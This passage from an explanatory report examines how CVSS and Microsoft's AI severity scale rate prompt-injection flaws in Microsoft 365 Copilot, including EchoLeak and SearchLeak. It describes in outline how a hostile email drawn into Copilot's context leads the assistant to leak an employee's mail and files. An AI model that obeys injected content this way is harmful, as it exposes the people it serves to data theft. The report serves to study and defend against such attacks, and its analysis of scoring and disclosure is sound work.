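| No user action needed | 7.5 |
| No user action, and harm beyond the component's security authority | 8.6 |
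| The same, with a limited ability to alter data (EchoLeak's answers) | 9.3 |

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both used Copilot to take data from an employee's mail and files, but Microsoft recorded harm beyond the flawed component's authority only for EchoLeak. That judgement alone accounts for 1.1 points in the table.

### Where CVSS fits LLM applications badly

CVSS does not record how often an attack succeeds. The closest metric is attack complexity, which is low if an attacker can expect repeatable success and high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. Changing SearchLeak's complexity from low to high would lower its score from 6.5 to 5.3. But an attack that works 40% of the time and one that works 1% of the time could both be rated high complexity, or both low if the assessor attributes their failures to chance rather than to special conditions.

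Microsoft's advisory gives SearchLeak a second score of 5.7, which accounts for Microsoft having a fix and knowing of no proven exploit code when it scored the flaw. Like the first score, it doesn't measure how often the attack works.

User interaction is hard to rate as yes or no, the only options in CVSS 3.1. Microsoft answered "no" for EchoLeak, but the attack worked only after an employee asked Copilot a question that brought the hostile email into its context. Counting that question as user interaction would lower the score from 9.3 to 8.2, or from "critical" to "high". It would also put the question in the same category as a click that the attacker had to persuade someone to make, though the employee was only using the product normally and had no suspicious link to avoid.

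User involvement also affects how much a low success rate protects people. An attacker who needs no click can send more emails, but if every attempt requires an employee to click another odd link, employees have more chances to notice the attack. CVSS scores complexity and user involvement separately, so it doesn't capture this difference.

The CVSS question about prior access concerns the attacker's permissions, not the agent's. SearchLeak's attacker needed no account, but Copilot could open everything the employee could. The loss of confidentiality might be rated "high" for both a warehouse worker's mailbox and a finance director's, although the director's might contain the salary list. Customers can adjust for this with an optional part of CVSS. SearchLeak's score rises from 6.5 to 8.3 if confidentiality is especially important to them and falls to 4.7 if it matters little. Someone has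 to make that adjustment for each deployment, and an agent's permissions can change whenever the company connects it to another tool.

### Severity scales made for AI

Microsoft introduced its own severity classification for AI systems in August 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). The current version rates a prompt injection by its result and by what the victim has to do. An injection that steals another user's data or performs privileged actions on their behalf is "critical" if it needs no user interaction and "important" if it needs one or more clicks. The rating for attacks that extract other users' messages to a model depends on how confidential the messages are.

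This scale covers what matters for an agent better than CVSS does, but it doesn't make ratings predictable. Under the table, SearchLeak would be "important" because it required a click, but the advisory rates it "critical". Microsoft describes the table as a guideline and also considers how easy an attack is, which may explain the higher rating. The table does not provide a way to convert a measured success rate into a severity level.

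Security volunteers are drafting broader scoring frameworks for AI systems, partly because a model's behaviour can change with retraining or different prompts. More detailed scores could make assessors consider factors they might otherwise overlook, but the scores would still depend on how the assessor weighs a rare, severe leak against a frequent, minor one.

Testers can avoid some of this ambiguity by reporting the facts behind the score. For the email assistant, they might report that a stranger who sent an email obtained a planted file in four of 100 attempts, that the employee only had to ask for a summary, and that the assistant could read every file open to that employee. The company could then see whether to repair the mail tool, the permissions or both, and recalculate the severity if its circumstances change.

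### What case reports can and cannot prove

A confirmed case proves that an attacker could have exploited a specific version of a product in a specific way, and its details help developers find similar weaknesses. Aim's three months of work also show that skilled researchers may find an attack that a two-week test would miss.

Individual cases can't show how common such paths are. Researchers choose which products to examine and seldom publish unsuccessful work. They also have reason to favour dramatic findings. Aim's team wanted to develop safeguards against the flaws it was looking for, and Varonis's report ends with an offer of a product demonstration. A count of published vulnerabilities could rise because products became weaker, because more researchers were looking or because vendors began paying for reports.

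Disclosure rules keep other cases out of public view. Coordinated disclosure favours publishing flaws that vendors have repaired, although researchers sometimes publish earlier, as with the Git flaws. Bounty rules discourage reports of jailbreaks and of attacks that seldom succeed. Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak programme sign a confidentiality agreement and may not disclose even resolved jailbreaks without permission. This keeps dangerous methods from spreading but also prevents outsiders from counting them.

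Incident databases can also err by treating a demonstrated attack as one that harmed someone. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry that the OECD doesn't present as its official view, describes SearchLeak as "directly causing harm", but Microsoft's advisory records no exploitation. Someone may still have exploited the flaw unnoticed, since Varonis considers attacks of this kind extremely difficult to detect. Unless evidence of a victim emerges, however, anyone using such a database to estimate how often AI systems cause harm should count SearchLeak as a repaired vulnerability.
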